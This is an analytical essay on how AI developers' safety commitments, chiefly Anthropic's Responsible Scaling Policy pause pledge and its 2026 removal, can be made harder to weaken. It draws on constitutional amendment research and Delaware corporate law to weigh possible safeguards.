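# Devices for making AI safety commitments resistant to later weakening

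## How AI safety commitments get weakened, and what binding one would take

AI safety commitments are public promises by developers of advanced AI models about when they will test a model for dangerous abilities, restrict its use, delay its release or stop training it. Most of them sit in a *safety framework*, a company policy that states which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches specified levels of danger. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these documents. But the frameworks are still company policy, and a company can usually rewrite its own.

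A rewrite *weakens* a commitment when it permits something the earlier version forbade or drops a duty. A *commitment device* is an arrangement that someone makes now to prevent a later change of course, penalize it or make it visible. The problem these devices address is much older than AI. People worried about AI companies going back on their word have proposed or tried many such devices, including clauses in a company's founding charter, contracts, court settlements and money that the company forfeits if it breaks a promise.

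### Why a promise to be careful later is hard to keep

A company that promises to hold back in the future gives up little on the day it makes the promise, and it soon gains trust from safety-minded recruits and patience from legislators. It has to hold back only later, and only if the danger proves real, which is likely to be when its models are at their most valuable and its rivals are close behind. Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* when the planner prefers it today but will prefer to drop it when the time comes to act, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between.

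The standard illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors onto the rocks, and he knows that once he hears it he will want to steer toward them. So he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He also plugs their ears with wax, which matters as much as the rope because the people restraining him must not be tempted too.

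A numerical example shows the same thing for a company. Suppose a pledge to pause brings it 10 units of benefit in trust and recruitment. There is a one-in-four chance that in two years its models will be too capable for its safeguards while rivals are close. Pausing would then lose it 30 units, net of the value it places on the added safety. If the company keeps its word, the pledge is worth 10 − (¼ × 30) = 2.5, so from today's standpoint it is worth making and keeping. But if the bad case occurs, the company will already have received its 10 units. It would lose 30 by pausing and only, say, 8 in reputation by rewriting the policy, so it rewrites the policy. If its rivals were far behind instead, so that pausing would lose it only 5, it would keep the pledge without any device.

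A device has to raise what the company loses by rewriting its promise from 8 to more than 30, or remove the option to rewrite. Raising the loss to 20 would change nothing in this case, though it would secure a pause that lost the company 15. The company may not want such a device. As long as outsiders believe its unsecured promise, that promise is worth 10 − (¼ × 8) = 8 to it, compared with 2.5 for a promise it had to keep. The company gains from binding itself only when outsiders stop believing the unsecured promise, so the demand for binding commitments will mostly have to come from the people who rely on them.

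A developer may drop a safety promise because keeping it has become expensive, or because it has learned that the promise was a mistake, and outsiders can't always tell which. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime pessimist about AI, takes the harsher view. Going from memory rather than a systematic count, he said that AI companies that had promised to do something expensive for safety in the future had reneged every time the expense came due, with one partial exception. The commentator thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the case that has done most to shape this debate.

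### The pause pledge of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around "AI Safety Levels", modeled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a set of model abilities with the safeguards the company would need before training or releasing such a model. Level 2 covered the models available at the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Anthropic's central commitment was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the safety procedures for the matching level.

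The procedure behind that sentence was fairly specific. Anthropic would test a model for the next level's abilities each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. If a test triggered a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, staff would stop training and examine whether the test had been set too cautiously. If it had, they would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. If not, training would stay stopped until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, in effect an attempt to shrink the 30 in the example above. It expected its Level 3 promises to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to restrict it within a year or two.

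Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy and said that Anthropic was "unilaterally adopting" the whole set of protocols. As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

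The 2023 document also set out how it could be amended. The board of directors could approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before acting on it. The same procedure applied to minor corrections and to weakening the policy, with one exception. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly toward catastrophe, the company could loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments and with its reasons made public as far as possible.

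Anthropic used the power several times before it changed the pledge. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between rounds of testing to six months, replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, and changed the self-copying threshold so that reaching it prompted more study rather than stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated Level 3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that Level 3 security had to stop. Anthropic logged each change with a reason, and some of the reasons were good, but several of the changes weakened its commitments.

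### Version 3.0

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved much of what the old policy had required of it at higher levels of danger, including security strong enough to keep states from stealing a model, to the industry list, and wrote of the items on that list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Regardless of what others do, it promised to maintain its Level 3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and keep a public roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay, but only in certain situations that depend on where competitors stand. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic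 lowered none of its existing safeguards. It gave up only commitments about what it would do in the future, which are the part of any safety framework that time inconsistency threatens.

The change followed the policy's amendment rule, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The Trust can give its views but cannot veto a change. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments, led the rewrite. Drake Thomas, another employee, said that staff had wide access to early discussion of such a regime in January 2025 and could read a near-final draft for at least three months before publication. thezvi reports confirmation that the board approved it only very recently. The company had thus debated the change internally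 for about thirteen months, but the public received the text only on the day it took effect.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that several of its founding hopes had failed. Thresholds fixed in advance had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. US government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged its own top tier of security for AI models "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would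 set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, a careful company pausing while careless ones advanced, had not yet arisen. No test had forced a pause. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the policy's first threshold for automating AI research, and added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, so the company rewrote the promise shortly before it might have had to keep it. This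 timing fits the pattern of time inconsistency, but it also fits the company's own account, in which it could see a bad rule coming into force and preferred to say so early. Even thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, credits it with announcing the change ahead of time instead of on the day of a breach.

### Had anyone said it was binding?

The sharpest dispute since has been about what Anthropic's staff led people to believe. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. He also says that people who predicted the company would simply amend the policy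 were dismissed or insulted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, added that the company and its staff had used the commitments to recruit safety-minded people and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to hard regulation.

Hubinger answers that he had only said where the lines were and never that they could not move. Thomas thinks critics have taken Hubinger's comment out of context, and he doubts that the pledge weakened regulation. But he accepts much of the remaining criticism. He thinks the 2023 text and many employees' statements about it in 2023 and 2024 "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than was warranted, and he includes himself among those who acted poorly. Williams and Freund similarly conclude that the policy always had a way out, but that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct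 it.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing breaking a rule with amending it. Anthropic never openly trained a model in violation of the pledge. Its staff could truthfully say that the policy bound the company as long as its wording stayed the same, but nothing bound the company to keep that wording. Readers who took "binding" to mean tied like Ulysses to the mast would have assumed that someone outside the company could stop it from changing the policy.

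Later events have not settled how the company would behave under real pressure. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay, and the shares rose about 7 percent. Reports differ on what was delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, with an extension possible in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the field must slow down, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He presents the company's recent measures as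 voluntary steps that it hopes to formalize over time.

This six-week delay, which raised the share price, is evidence that a developer can slow down without a pledge and that investors will not always punish it for doing so. It is weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long pause when rivals were about to overtake it, and the managers who chose this delay can also end it.

### The case for keeping policies easy to revise

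One can seriously argue that Anthropic's mistake was to sound so firm in 2023, and that its later flexibility was a virtue. The company wrote the first policy for systems that did not exist. It described this as building the airplane while flying it, and warned that its sketch of the higher levels would probably look little like the final version.

A device that froze Anthropic's 2023 policy would have held the company to guesses for years. The self-copying threshold was a placeholder, used while the company worked out what to worry about, and Anthropic later concluded that abilities at that level did not call for Level 3 safeguards. The three-month testing schedule led teams to run tests often when they should have been improving them. In its first annual review, the company said it had finished one round three days late and that the extra days had improved the results. The policy also called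 for a sixfold safety margin between a warning and real danger, which nobody knew how to measure. For biology, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models are out by the time such studies produce results.

A rigid rule can also bias the evidence it depends on. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, the people making the declaration have a strong incentive to find that it has not. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite. It is probably the best of them, because it suggests that locking the text would only shift the pressure to weaken the policy from the wording to the measurements. Thomas adds that voluntary policies are a low-stakes way to discover that a rule is bad before a legislature writes it into law. Even Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable, though he concludes that Anthropic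 should never have published it and should be held accountable for doing so.

These arguments are strong on testing intervals, safety margins and the exact position of thresholds, where Anthropic learned something technical and acted on it, but weaker on the pause itself. The principle that a developer should not build what it cannot make safe did not depend on a three-month schedule, and the company's main reason for giving it up was the behavior of competitors, which was already a known problem before 2026. A sensible device might therefore protect only the core duty and leave the technical details open to change, or make a policy easy to tighten and hard to loosen.

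That line is hard to draw in practice. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February 2026, most recently in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in July 2026. The policy now specifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools dramatically speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress have slowed. One can read that as a clarification or a loosening, and somebody would have to decide which it is.

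### Four questions for any device

The 2023 pledge failed to hold for reasons that generalize, and they suggest four questions to ask of any arrangement meant to do better.

The first is who can change the commitment. The board could change the pledge on a proposal from the chief executive, who would also have had to manage the commercial damage of a pause. The Trust, whose members had no money at risk, could only advise. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, has the same amendment rule. An arrangement does more to protect a commitment when it gives a say to somebody who does not stand to lose from keeping it.

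Changing its commitment took Anthropic staff time and lost it considerable trust among people who follow AI safety closely. Williams and Freund think the pledge at least made defiance riskier, since releasing a model in violation of it would have drawn far more scrutiny than a risk report that admits a danger and proceeds anyway. But they, too, had thought an actual pause unlikely. To resist weakening, a commitment must be more damaging to change than to keep, even when keeping it is hardest, and consequences that seem serious in a calm year may not be enough then.

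The pledge's removal was fairly easy to notice. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online with a log of changes, and the press reported the removal as a retreat. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a weakening that leaves the wording unchanged, such as a generous reading of a test result. Even when the company itself announced the delay of November 2026, two news reports gave different accounts of it.

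The last factor is who can enforce the commitment. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework, and nothing in the 2023 text gave an outsider the right to demand a pause. Employees could report violations and the board could act on them, but only departures from the policy then in force counted as violations. The company also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer applying that standard to the events of February 2026 would most likely have found that the company had complied.

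## Constitutional entrenchment and what amendment rules achieve

Anthropic's board could remove the pause pledge by the same vote it would have used to correct a date. In most countries, a legislature cannot change the constitution so easily, because the drafters *entrenched* it, making it harder to change than an ordinary law. They set out the harder procedure in an *amendment rule*.

*Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2021) compares the amendment rules of 94 democracies. Many require a supermajority. In Germany, two-thirds of all members of each parliamentary chamber must agree. Others require the consent of several bodies, such as a legislature and then the voters in a referendum. Some impose a delay. In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, one of them by three-fifths, with a general election in between. Some constitutions forbid certain changes outright,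 typically to human rights or the form of government.

In Greece, a new electoral law applies at the next election only if two-thirds of parliament support it. Otherwise it waits until the election after that. A governing party with a narrow majority can therefore change the voting system, but not for the next election. In France an ordinary law is enough, and politicians switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back in 1986.

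Where a constitution can be amended by more than one route, the easiest route determines how well it is protected. When Matteo Renzi was Italy's prime minister, he wanted to cut the Senate's powers. He could seek two-thirds of both chambers, or majorities in both followed by a referendum. Two-thirds of senators would not vote to cut their own powers, so he chose the second route, and voters rejected the change.

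### Why the amendment rule has to protect itself

Suppose a company's safety framework has two clauses. Clause 1 requires the company to pause training if its safeguards fall behind its models. Clause 2 allows the board to change clause 1 only if eight of the nine directors agree. Five directors want to drop the pause requirement, three fewer than they need. But the framework has no special rule for changing clause 2, so they delete it by simple majority. Clause 1 then needs only a simple majority to change, and the same five directors delete it at the same meeting.

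The remedy is *double entrenchment*: the drafters write clause 2 so that changing either clause takes eight votes.

Anthropic never protected the amendment procedure in its Responsible Scaling Policy from change, and it loosened the terms of the policy's emergency exit before using them. In 2023 it described its procedural commitments, including the amendment procedure, as something it might modify or strengthen. The emergency exit in that version required consultation with governments. By version 2.2, in May 2025, a footnote set a lower bar. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Instead of having to consult governments, Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. Anthropic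 also relaxed its notice requirement. Version 2.2 required it to publish a change before the change took effect, while version 3.4 allows it to publish on the same day.

### The evidence on amendment rules

Political scientists disagree about whether strict amendment rules keep a text from changing. *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz, 1994) examined all the amendments in the 50 American states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Harder procedures went with fewer amendments. Lutz's equation, based on the difficulty of the procedure and the length of the text, predicted amendment rates close to the real ones. But the difficulty index did not work well when another researcher tried to extend it to new countries.

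Ginsburg and Melton (2015) examined up to 790 constitutions in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* None of the features of amendment rules they tested had a statistically significant relationship with how often countries amended their constitutions, and some relationships ran in the unexpected direction. A better predictor was *amendment culture*, their term for a society's shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

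That measure is questionable. If a country keeps its old amendment rule in its new constitution, the past rate of amendment already reflects the rule's effect. Tsebelis adds that putting past amendment rates into the model inflates their estimated effect and shrinks the estimated effects of the other variables. The measure also gives odd results for individual countries. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that the measure makes American amendment culture look rigid, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation.

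Tsebelis tested this differently, giving each democracy a rigidity score that adds up the share of votes an amendment needs in each elected body. Greece scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10. Germany scores 0.864, which is two-thirds multiplied by 1.281, because the parties hold different shares of its two chambers, plus a small increment for counting absent members. He left out the years in which a country was not democratic, since an autocrat can ignore the constitution. An increase of one standard deviation in rigidity went with a drop of about a third of a standard deviation in the frequency of amendment. This effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. With rigidity as the only explanatory variable, a coefficient of that size accounts for about 11 percent of the variation between countries.

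Almost all countries with rigid amendment rules amended their constitutions rarely, while countries with flexible rules varied a great deal, because being able to amend easily doesn't mean wanting to. Tsebelis also asked experts on each country to grade its amendments by importance, and the link between rigid rules and rare amendment was stronger for the important ones. Removing a pledge to pause from a company's safety framework would belong in the top grade.

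A hard amendment procedure probably makes large changes rarer in places where people follow procedures, but other things matter more. In Britain, the clearest case, Parliament can change the constitution by a simple majority, but Contiades and Fotiadou (2016) observe in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* that a culture of political self-restraint holds it back. All these numbers also call for caution because countries choose their own amendment rules. A country that dislikes amendments may write a strict rule for that reason, and the effect of its attitude would then be wrongly attributed to the rule.

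### How long constitutions last

Entrenchment has a poor record of making constitutions permanent. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), found that only half of all constitutions last more than nineteen years. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), treats ambitious executives as a principal threat and finds that wars and other crises destabilize the constitutional order. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert, whom Leviton interviewed in *Made to Be Broken*, gives a longer average of forty-three years for democracies. He also recalls that in 1669 John Locke wrote a constitution for Carolina that nobody was ever supposed to amend, and that it failed.

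Elkins and his co-authors think design can lower the risk, and one of the features they recommend is flexibility. Norway is their best example. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. Norway's had lasted 200, and they credited the ease of changing it. They argued that people who cannot adjust their constitution will end up replacing it.

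Critics of rigid texts also commonly object that people who can't amend them will reinterpret them instead. This is plausible, but Contiades and Fotiadou consider it far from clear that making a text harder to amend leads to more informal change.

The durability of a safety commitment should be measured by whether the promise itself survives, not by how long the document containing it lasts. Norway's constitution survived because Norwegians kept changing it. Anthropic's policy has also survived through revision and is now in its ninth version, but the critics of February 2026 cared about whether one promise in it would survive.

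### Binding yourself and binding others

The comparison between constitutions and Ulysses owes much to the social theorist Jon Elster, whose *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) treated constitutions as a way for a society to tie its own hands. Elster later came to doubt this view. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits much of the change to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that political actors want to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

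The people who adopted the pause pledge in 2023 were making a rule for later directors, executives and investors as well as for themselves. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was one of those who came later. Binding other people has an advantage as a safety device, because the people who make the commitment need not be the ones who are later tempted to undo it. But it also weakens the commitment's moral claim. Ulysses had agreed to be tied up, whereas a director appointed in 2026 may never have thought the pledge was wise, and may know things about AI that its drafters did not.

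### What changes when the rule belongs to a company

A supermajority rule protects much less on a small board than in a parliament. Suppose each voter independently has a 70 percent chance of favoring a change, and the rule requires 80 percent of the votes. The change passes about 2 percent of the time in an assembly of 100 members, but about 53 percent of the time on a board of five. Directors are also not very independent, because they hear the same briefings from the same executives.

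Directors are easier to replace than legislators. If two directors block a change, whoever appoints them can choose others and hold the vote again, whereas replacing a blocking minority of legislators means persuading voters in a general election.

Many countries give the job of interpreting the constitution to a court whose judges the government cannot readily dismiss. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left unintended ambiguities to the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, the same two people who propose amendments. Courts are only part of the reason constitutions hold. Tsebelis treats a democratic constitution as a contract with no outside enforcer, which works because citizens can recognize a breach and act together against it. Employees are probably a company's closest equivalent to these citizens, but they can recognize a breach only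 if managers give them enough information.

Constitutions also change much less often than AI safety policies. The democracies in Tsebelis's sample amended their constitutions about once every four years on average. The first eight versions of Anthropic's safety policy lasted an average of just over four months, and version 3.2 lasted 27 days. A ten-year lock would be unremarkable in a constitution, but in an AI safety policy it would cover several generations of models.

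### A waiting period and a second vote

Delay is the constitutional tool that adapts most easily to a company, because it doesn't require a large electorate. A version for a safety framework might work like this:

1. The procedure covers any change that weakens the duty to pause, and any change to the procedure itself. The board can change everything else, such as testing intervals, by an ordinary vote.
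2. If a single director or trustee objects that a change weakens the duty, the board has to treat it as a weakening.
3. The board votes on the new text and publishes it the same day, with its reasons.
4. The old text stays in force for 90 days.
5. The board votes again on the same text. If it changes the substance, the 90 days start over.

If Anthropic had been following these rules when it published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, version 2.2 would have stayed in force until 25 May, and outsiders would have read the new text as a proposal.

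A three-month waiting period would have had some clear benefits. After version 3.0 took effect, readers noticed that it didn't make clear what it would mean for AI to double the rate of progress, or whether the company remained free to pause when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic clarified both points on 2 April, but with a waiting period it could have done so before the policy took effect. Any model it assessed in those three months would also have faced the old threshold for automating AI research, which the company was finding hard to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to produce a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own, though not automatically to stop. Employees who had joined because of the pledge, or legislators who had relied on it, would have had three months to object while they could still make a difference.

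The company would almost certainly have dropped the pledge anyway. The same directors would have voted twice, facing the same competitors and the same government, after the company had debated the change for thirteen months. Greece holds an election between the two votes on an amendment, but Contiades and Fotiadou argue that this prolongs the process and hardly affects opinion on the amendment, because Greeks vote on parties' general programs. Norway's rule at least allows for a change of personnel because, as The Local explains, a proposal made after one general election has to wait for a vote until after the next. A company could copy that feature by giving the second vote to people other than the directors who cast the first, but it would then rely more on those people's independence than on the delay.

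In the previous section's numerical example, a pause would lose the company 30 units. Suppose that pause lasts a year, so the company loses 2.5 units a month. With no waiting period, the company can escape the pause by rewriting its policy, which loses it 8 units in reputation. With a 90-day wait, it must first pause for three months and lose another 7.5 units, for a total of 15.5. That is still less than 30, so the company still rewrites the policy. The wait would have to last about nine months for rewriting to stop being worthwhile. In effect, a 90-day rule turns an open-ended pledge to pause into a firm pledge to pause for 90 days, which is less than Anthropic promised in 2023 but more than it was bound to deliver.

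Even this works only if the board does not see the temptation coming. A board that expects a costly pause can start the waiting period early and lose nothing by it. Anthropic could have done so at any point during its long internal debate. The Greek electoral rule suggests a stricter version, in which a weakened duty applies only to models that begin training at least a year after the vote. Few boards can predict their competitive position that far ahead. But a company with a mistaken rule would have to keep it for a year, so the list of protected duties would have to be very short.

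The fifth rule also works only if the board is willing to hold the second vote. If the procedure exists only in a company policy, the directors could ignore it and adopt the new text at once, and outsiders might have no way to stop them. To prevent that, the company would have to put the procedure in a document the board cannot rewrite alone, such as its charter.

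## What corporate law lets a board bind

A company's rules are ranked, and a higher rule overrides a lower one when they conflict. The charter, which the founders file with the state to create the company, ranks highest. The bylaws, which cover matters such as meetings and elections, rank second. Board resolutions rank third, and the policies that directors and managers use to run the business, including safety frameworks, rank last.

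Lower rules are also easier to change. Managers can usually rewrite a policy, and a board can reverse its own resolution at its next meeting. Stockholders can always amend the bylaws, and so can the board if the charter gives it that power, as most charters do. Amending the charter normally takes a proposal from the board and the votes of a majority of all voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If there are 100 voting shares, an amendment with 45 votes for and 15 against fails. In the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, a stockholder sued a company for allegedly announcing that an amendment needed only more votes for than against.

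Delaware law matters most here because Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. As Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* explains, the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs, including relations among its stockholders and managers, wherever the company does business. Delaware allows a charter to require more than a majority vote for a given change, and the statute automatically adds double entrenchment by letting stockholders repeal such a clause only by the same larger vote.

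This gives less protection if the directors, or people close to them, hold most of the shareholder votes, because they can propose an amendment and then pass it themselves.

### Section 141(a) and the next board

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board of directors manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided in this chapter or in its certificate" (its charter). Directors also owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. Together, these rules make it hard for a board to bind future boards without a charter term.

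The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (1998). Mentor Graphics had offered $12.125 a share for Quickturn, which made equipment for testing chip designs, and planned to replace the directors who opposed the sale. Quickturn had a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover prohibitively expensive unless the board cancels it. At a meeting in August 1998, the directors tried to slow Mentor down by amending the bylaws to delay any stockholder-called meeting for at least 90 days. They also changed the pill so that a newly elected board could not cancel it for six months if doing so would help whoever had backed the new directors' election.

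The lower court upheld the bylaw, and Mentor did not appeal that point. The Supreme Court struck down the six-month restriction. Although the restriction limited the new directors in only one respect and only temporarily, it took away their power over a possible sale of the company, a matter of fundamental importance to stockholders, and Quickturn's charter did not authorize that.

A board resolution barring later boards from dropping the pause pledge for a year would probably meet the same objection, because few decisions are more central to management than whether to release a company's main product. A resolution imposing the previous section's 90-day waiting period on later boards would probably meet it too.

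Stockholders can adopt bylaws without the board. Bylaws can regulate how a board decides, for instance by requiring more than a majority of directors, but they are much less reliable for dictating what it decides. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court also found that a bylaw conflicted with section 141(a), because it would have forced directors to spend company money even when doing so would breach their duties.

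### Promises without an exit

A board might try to get around these limits by making its promise in a contract with someone else. The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc.* (2003) shows the danger of making such a contract too binding.

NCS, a supplier of pharmacy services to nursing homes, was in default on about $350 million of debt when a competitor, Genesis, offered to merge with it. Genesis had lost an earlier deal to a late bid from Omnicare and wanted a contract that nobody could break. NCS agreed to put the merger to a stockholder vote even if its board changed its mind. Two stockholders who together held more than 65 percent of the votes, and who both sat on the four-member board, irrevocably promised to vote for the merger. Omnicare then offered more than twice as much for the shares. The board withdrew its support for the Genesis merger, but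 the contracts guaranteed that it would be approved anyway.

The court voted three to two not to enforce the arrangement. The majority held that the directors should have insisted on a *fiduciary out*, a clause that lets a board escape a contract when its duties require it. The dissenters replied that the board had secured the only rescue then available to a company near bankruptcy, and that judges should respect a careful bargain even when a better offer arrives later. Many lawyers and scholars agree with the dissenters. *Out with Fiduciary Out?* (Firer and Libson, 2023) describes critics' argument that the rule prevents urgent deals that need complete certainty.

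A fiduciary out would seriously weaken a safety promise. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so they would have the strongest case for using the out when keeping the promise had become very expensive. In the first section's example, this is the year when a pause would lose the company 30 units.

*Omnicare* may not extend that far. It concerned a merger in which minority stockholders had only the board to protect them, and courts routinely enforce commercial contracts that turn out badly. A company that has agreed to buy from a single supplier, for example, remains bound even if its directors find a better one. A promise never to release a model without a particular test falls between the merger and the supply contract, and no court has decided which it resembles more.

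### *Moelis* and section 122(18)

The next major case concerned that boundary. Ken Moelis, the founder of an investment bank, signed an agreement with his company in 2014, one day before its shares began trading. The agreement required the board to get his written consent before taking any of eighteen kinds of action, covering nearly everything a board does. It had no end date, and the board could not terminate it.

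Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, held that the consent rights violated section 141(a). Laster thought judges could distinguish acceptable contractual limits on a board from unacceptable ones, although the company had argued that all contracts limit a board and that no sensible distinction was possible. A lender may forbid a borrower to pay dividends, because the restriction protects a loan. Moelis's agreement, by contrast, served no underlying commercial deal, and its terms mostly restricted the board rather than the company. It was an internal arrangement about who governs, which belongs in the charter. Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted by putting the terms in the charter or by holding preferred stock with special voting rights.

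Soon afterward, in *Wagner v. BRP Group*, the Delaware Court of Chancery also struck down a much narrower right, a founder's veto over significant decisions about senior officers. In the first half of 2024, a contractual veto over model releases would clearly have been at risk of being struck down too.

The legislature then authorized this kind of contract. Since August 2024, section 122(18) of the Delaware Code has let a company make one with current or prospective stockholders, "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The company can promise to refrain from specified actions, or to get another person's approval first, in return for whatever minimum payment or other benefit its board sets. A court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the company's charter or that would be illegal if the charter contained it. The statute leaves fiduciary duties in place, so the argument from *Omnicare* still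 applies.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* judgment. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that the question was whether the agreement was void, in which case nothing could rescue it, or voidable, in which case it stood unless somebody challenged it in time. The court held that the agreement was only voidable, because the company could have reached the same ends lawfully, and that the pension fund had sued far too late, about nine years after the signing. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the provisions were valid in the first place. The court also did not address the substance of the new statute.

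A safety promise in a stockholder agreement is therefore much more legally secure than it was in early 2024. Even a flawed promise can become safe from challenge after three years, the usual time limit for such suits. But section 122(18) is available to everyone, so an investor could use it to demand a veto over any delay in releasing a model, and the board could grant one. The best defense is a contrary charter term, which would make the investor's veto unenforceable.

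### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both *public benefit corporations*. A Delaware company gets this status by naming a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit.

This mainly gives directors permission to put safety ahead of profit. If stockholders complain that a pause has wasted their money, the directors can answer that the law required them to weigh other interests too. But the statute sets no minimum weight for safety. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. In most situations, pausing and releasing would both pass that test. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*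 (2025), from a group of lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee, notes that in an ordinary company of this type only stockholders have recourse if the directors grossly disregard the mission.

Few stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. Those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company and $10 billion for a 2 percent stake. Only giant investors can meet that threshold, but a stock market listing would lower it to $2 million, which is within reach of a small pension fund.

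The remedies are weak as well. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty, and most charters excuse directors from paying damages for anything short of those. A judge could still block a planned release, but the plaintiffs would have to learn of it and reach court before it happened.

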